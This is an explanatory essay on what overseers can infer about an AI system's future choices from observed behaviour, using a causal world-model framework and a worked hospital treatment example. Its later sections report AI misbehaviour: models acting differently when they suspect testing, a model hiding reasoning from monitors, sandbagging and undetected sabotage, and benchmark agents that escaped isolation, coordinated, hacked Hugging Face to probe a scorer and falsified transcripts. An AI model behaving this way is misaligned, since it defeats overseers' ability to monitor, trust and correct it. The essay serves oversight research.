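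Bellot and colleagues describe a world model as a set of equations that calculate each variable from other variables and from hidden factors. An intervention, such as a drug that holds a patient's blood pressure at a set level, replaces the equation for that variable with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. They claim only that the AI system behaves as if it used such equations, not that it contains them.

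A system is "grounded" in a setting if its world model gives the right probabilities for what follows each action there. A system that has learned by trial and error in that setting may come close to being grounded. But a grounded system can still be wrong about what would happen under other conditions.

### Two world models that fit the same data

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we'll call a tablet and an injection, for each patient. Each treatment either works or fails, and the results depend on the patient's blood pressure.

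| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Tablet works | Injection works |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Low | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone who takes it high blood pressure. People whose blood pressure is high without the drug may differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded, such as their general fitness. So the system might not choose the injection for all of these patients, even though the injection has always worked for patients with high blood pressure.

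Bellot and colleagues give two world models that both reproduce the table exactly. In the first, the injection would work for 80% of the patients on the drug and the tablet for 20%. In the second, the injection would work for 40% and the tablet for 80%, because raising a patient's blood pressure makes the tablet work and the injection fail. A system with the first model would choose the injection, and a system with the second would choose the tablet. Watching either system for longer in the original hospital wouldn't reveal which model it has.

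### What the observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues call a system weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one action under every world model that fits the data, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for an overseer if the action she can rule out is the dangerous one.

To rule out an action, the overseer looks at the preference gap, which is the value the system expects from some alternative minus the value it expects from that action. If the smallest possible gap is above zero, the system must prefer the alternative.

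In the hospital, the drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already high. The injection works for all of them, and the tablet works for half, or 20% of all patients. The system could believe anything about the other 60%. It may therefore expect the injection to work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients, and the tablet for between 20% and 80%. The injection's advantage over the tablet could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the tablet's advantage over the injection could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Without any data both numbers would be −1, so the data do narrow the possibilities a little.

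She could learn much more if the new condition were already common. Suppose it held for a share s of the patients she saw, and among them the two treatments worked at rates a and b. The smallest gap in favour of the first treatment is then

s × (a − b) − (1 − s)

If 90% of the patients had high blood pressure, and one treatment worked for 90% of those patients and the other for 10%, this is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62. The observer can then rule out the worse treatment.

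The result can't be above zero when s is one half or less, however different the treatments are. Unless she has further information, the new condition must have held in more than half of what she saw.

Predictions about a particular group are harder still. Suppose a tenth of the patients with high blood pressure have headaches, and the treatments work for 90% and 10% of them too. The observer wants to know what the system will choose for patients with headaches. For all she knows, the system believes that the drug will give headaches to everyone whose blood pressure it raises. Those patients are 10% of the total, so they would outnumber the 9% she has data on. The theorem's general formula now gives −0.15, and she can't rule out that the system will choose the worse treatment for them.

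Bellot and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, two world models fit the data but lead to different choices. Neither a cleverer analysis of the same data nor a faster computer can then determine which choice the system would make. A faster computer would, however, help someone observing the guard who decrypts badge numbers.

### Weaker assumptions

A real system's probabilities will be slightly off even in the setting where it learned. It may also have learned to pursue a proxy, a goal that only resembles the intended one. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the smallest gaps for both cases. For the first, they assume the system's probabilities are within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the true ones. For the second, they assume the system pursues a proxy for health, and that at least 90% of the patients for whom a treatment works also count as healthy by that proxy. The last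 column applies the same reasoning to the example in which 90% of patients had high blood pressure.

| What the observer assumes | Injection over tablet | Tablet over injection | Better over worse treatment, 90% example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.62 |
| It is approximately grounded | −0.55 | −0.88 | 0.42 |
| It is grounded but pursues a proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.27 |

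Bellot and colleagues found −0.55 and −0.88 by sampling, which can miss the worst case. Shifting 0.1 of probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9. With either pair of values, small errors in the system's probabilities have a limited effect, and in the last column the observer can still rule out the worse treatment.

A proxy goal is a more serious problem than the small changes in the first two columns suggest. The assumption limits how often the system counts a success as a failure, but not how often it counts a failure as a success. The system might therefore count every outcome of the worse treatment as a success, so under this assumption alone the smallest gap can never be above zero. If the observer also knows that the system counts at most 10% of failures as successes, the figure in the last column rises from −0.27 to 0.46. So she most needs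 to know whether the system would accept outcomes that its designers would call failures.

Bellot and colleagues also allow for a system that ignores small differences by requiring the gap to exceed some threshold. The usual choice rule gives every action some chance of being chosen. With a gap of 0.62, a system would still choose the worse treatment 0.2% of the time if β were 10, and 35% of the time if β were 1.

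A further assumption is that the observer knows how every action turns out in the original setting. In practice, this means the system must sometimes have tried each action, which is a safety problem because some actions are too dangerous to try, except perhaps in a simulation.

### When nobody knows what will change

So far the observer and the system have both known exactly what the new condition is. Suppose instead that the system moves to a hospital with older patients and learns only that something about blood pressure differs there. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any action. The smallest gap is −1 for every pair of actions, whatever the data from the first hospital.

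Some information about the new setting helps. If both the system and the observer know that 90% of the older patients have high blood pressure, the smallest gaps for those patients are at least −0.55 in favour of the injection and −1 in favour of the tablet. The formula for these bounds isn't exact, so the system may be more predictable than these bounds indicate.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

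An overseer may also want to know whether a system believes that its decisions are unfair or harmful. Under the definition of fairness Bellot and colleagues use, a decision is fair to a patient if, according to the system's own world model, the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

Suppose a treatment works for 70% of the women who receive it. The system could believe that if these same patients had been men, it would have worked for any share of them, from none to all. The fairness gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the success rate, this range includes zero, so the observer can never conclude from behaviour that the system believes it is being unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, so she can't conclude that the system believes it is being even roughly fair.

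Harm is easier to limit. A treatment harms a patient if the default treatment would have worked for that patient and the chosen one doesn't. In the first hospital, the tablet works for 40% of patients and the injection fails for 40%. Choosing the injection over the tablet harms 40% of patients if these are the same people, and nobody if the two groups don't overlap, so the system's belief about harm must lie between 0% and 40%. (The paper's formula uses the injection's success rate where it should use the failure rate, but it gives the same range here.) If the injection worked for 95% of patients, the system could believe that it harms at most 5%.

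### Systems that recognise tests

A developer who tests an AI system before release uses its behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour after release, but the system may be able to tell the two settings apart. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that they took fewer covert actions when they thought so.

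We can treat "this doesn't look like a test" as the new condition. Suppose the system fails to recognise only 20% of the tests as tests, and in those the harmless action always turns out well for it and the harmful one never does. The smallest gap is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the observer can't rule out the harmful action in real use. If the system failed to recognise 90% of the tests, the smallest gap would be 0.8. Adding tests that the system recognises lowers s, the share it fails to recognise, and makes the bound worse.

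This is arguably too pessimistic, because under the bounds a single world model that fits the data can rule out a conclusion, however far-fetched the model is. Engineers trust a bridge after testing it, although some strange theory of steel would fit the same tests and predict a collapse. An observer with a prior over world models could similarly reach a useful conclusion, but her confidence would depend on the prior, and it isn't obvious which world models are far-fetched when a system may have reasons to behave well only when tested.

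Bellot and colleagues leave out what a system says about itself, because its words may not match its actions. But many current systems write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, this evidence has become weaker. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed.

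Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to hide something, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Still, an overseer should now conclude less from reasoning that looks harmless. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that a system has a hidden goal. If its reasoning would reveal such a goal 90% of the time, a record with no sign of one lowers the chance to 0.1%. If the reasoning would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls only to 0.5%. Reading more records from the same system may not help, since a system that hides its goal once may do so every time.

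### Why did the agents attack?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a benchmark of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first explanation, according to The Decoder, was that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

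About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be primarily an attempt to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents' goal could be determined from their written reasoning and messages to one another, but not from the break-in alone, because agents with a different goal could also have had reason to break in.

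The agents' beliefs explain why the second goal made sense to them. Many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they wanted to know how it made its decisions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check. An observer who assumed the agents knew the real rules would have made the same kind of mistake as someone who assumes the woman with the cereal knows her kettle works.

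The agents' reasons for joining varied. In a summary of the investigation, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that some joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials.

Other actions remained ambiguous even when the agents' reasoning was available. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. They may have done so out of concern for the group, but some of them believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score, so even an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to refuse. One of them reasoned this way. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment shortly before submitting its work because the benefit to the others seemed too small to justify the risk to its own task. This suggests that it cared about its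 own score, but doesn't show how much weight it would have given the group if the benefit had been larger.

METR acknowledges limits to these conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol. These reviewing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the reviewing agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR couldn't rule out that some reviewing agents lied, and Sol had been responsible for about 5% of the activity in the incident. The agents in the incident had also falsified parts of more than 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment.

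Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators searched for such cases, so the finding is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the same transcripts and the same AI readers. The finding about the scorer is better supported because it doesn't depend on agents admitting to anything they had reason to hide from one another. Hundreds of agents planned the work together in their messages, and their actions matched their plans.

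The investigators also couldn't test the main model in a new situation, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They could only study what it had already done. It was an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the activity.

### What would narrow the range?

An overseer who can still run a system can watch it in more environments. Suppose a hospital's new patients will all have high blood pressure and eat a low-salt diet. If only 30% of the original patients met both conditions, the overseer can't rule out the system choosing either treatment. But suppose the system is also grounded in a second hospital, where every patient eats a low-salt diet and 90% have high blood pressure. If the treatments work for 90% and 10% of the patients there with high blood pressure, the smallest possible gap between the treatments' success rates for the new patients is 0.62, so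 the overseer can rule out the worse one. Bellot and colleagues show that the overseer can also combine hospitals, taking the lowest possible value of one treatment from one hospital and the highest possible value of the other from another.

AI systems are convenient to study this way because a developer can copy them and change one feature of the environment at a time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

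The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67% of the time. An observer might infer that the agent wants keys, that it mistakenly thinks it needs one, or that objects of this kind distract it. These explanations predict different behaviour if there is a penalty for picking up the key, so the next environment to try is one with such a penalty.

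Causal knowledge can help even more than another environment. If the system and the observer both know that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery, the success rates for patients with high blood pressure also apply to patients on the drug, so the injection would work for all of them and the tablet for half. The smallest gap is 0.5, which rules out the tablet even though only 40% of the original patients had high blood pressure.

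Bellot and colleagues weaken this assumption by requiring it to hold only within recorded groups. Suppose that among patients with high blood pressure, the injection works for 90% of the young and 80% of the old, and the tablet for 50% and 40%. Whatever the drug does to the mix of young and old, the injection works for at least 80% and the tablet for at most 50%, so the gap is at least 30 percentage points. The system has to accept the assumption too, because its beliefs determine what it does. The equations also have no natural way to represent feedback, which is extensive when 1,200 agents reply to one another.

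Another proposal is to infer a language model's rewards from its outputs. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a tool for probing the otherwise opaque reward functions that such models learn in training. It suggests using cognitive models of people as a further benchmark for checking those reward functions under different assumptions about how people think. As with people, many combinations of rewards and planning would produce the same outputs. Even an observer who knew the correct reward function couldn't predict from it alone what the system would do in a new setting. In the hospital example, the observer knew the system's goal from the start and lacked only its world model.

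Measurements of a system's internal activity can provide evidence about both. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct the maze from the language model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks pointless in the real maze may therefore make sense in the maze as the model represents it. In the hospital example, suppose a probe could identify which of the two world models the system was using with 90% accuracy. An observer who had considered them equally likely could then give odds of 9 to 1 on what the system would choose.

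Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model that writes computer code. They gave it 253 assignments, each with two to four steps, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They tried to describe the next step in words before the model began writing it, using 122 of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Descriptions taken at the end of the previous line matched what the model then did about 60% of the time, and those taken three tokens (short pieces of text) before the step began matched over 90% of the time. A second language model judged the matches and also accepted partial ones.

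They also copied the activity of these heads into a run where the model was writing in a different programming language. The model then usually carried out the copied step in code suited to that language. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the activity influences what the model does.

However, when the researchers prevented the 122 heads from reading the assignment, the model could still do most of the steps. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads. The information can evidently take other routes, so an overseer who reads only the 122 heads may find a goal there but can't conclude that the model has no other. In the main tests, each step was also written in the assignment, so the researchers could check every description against the right answer. An overseer looking for a goal that nobody gave the system couldn't check descriptions this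 way.
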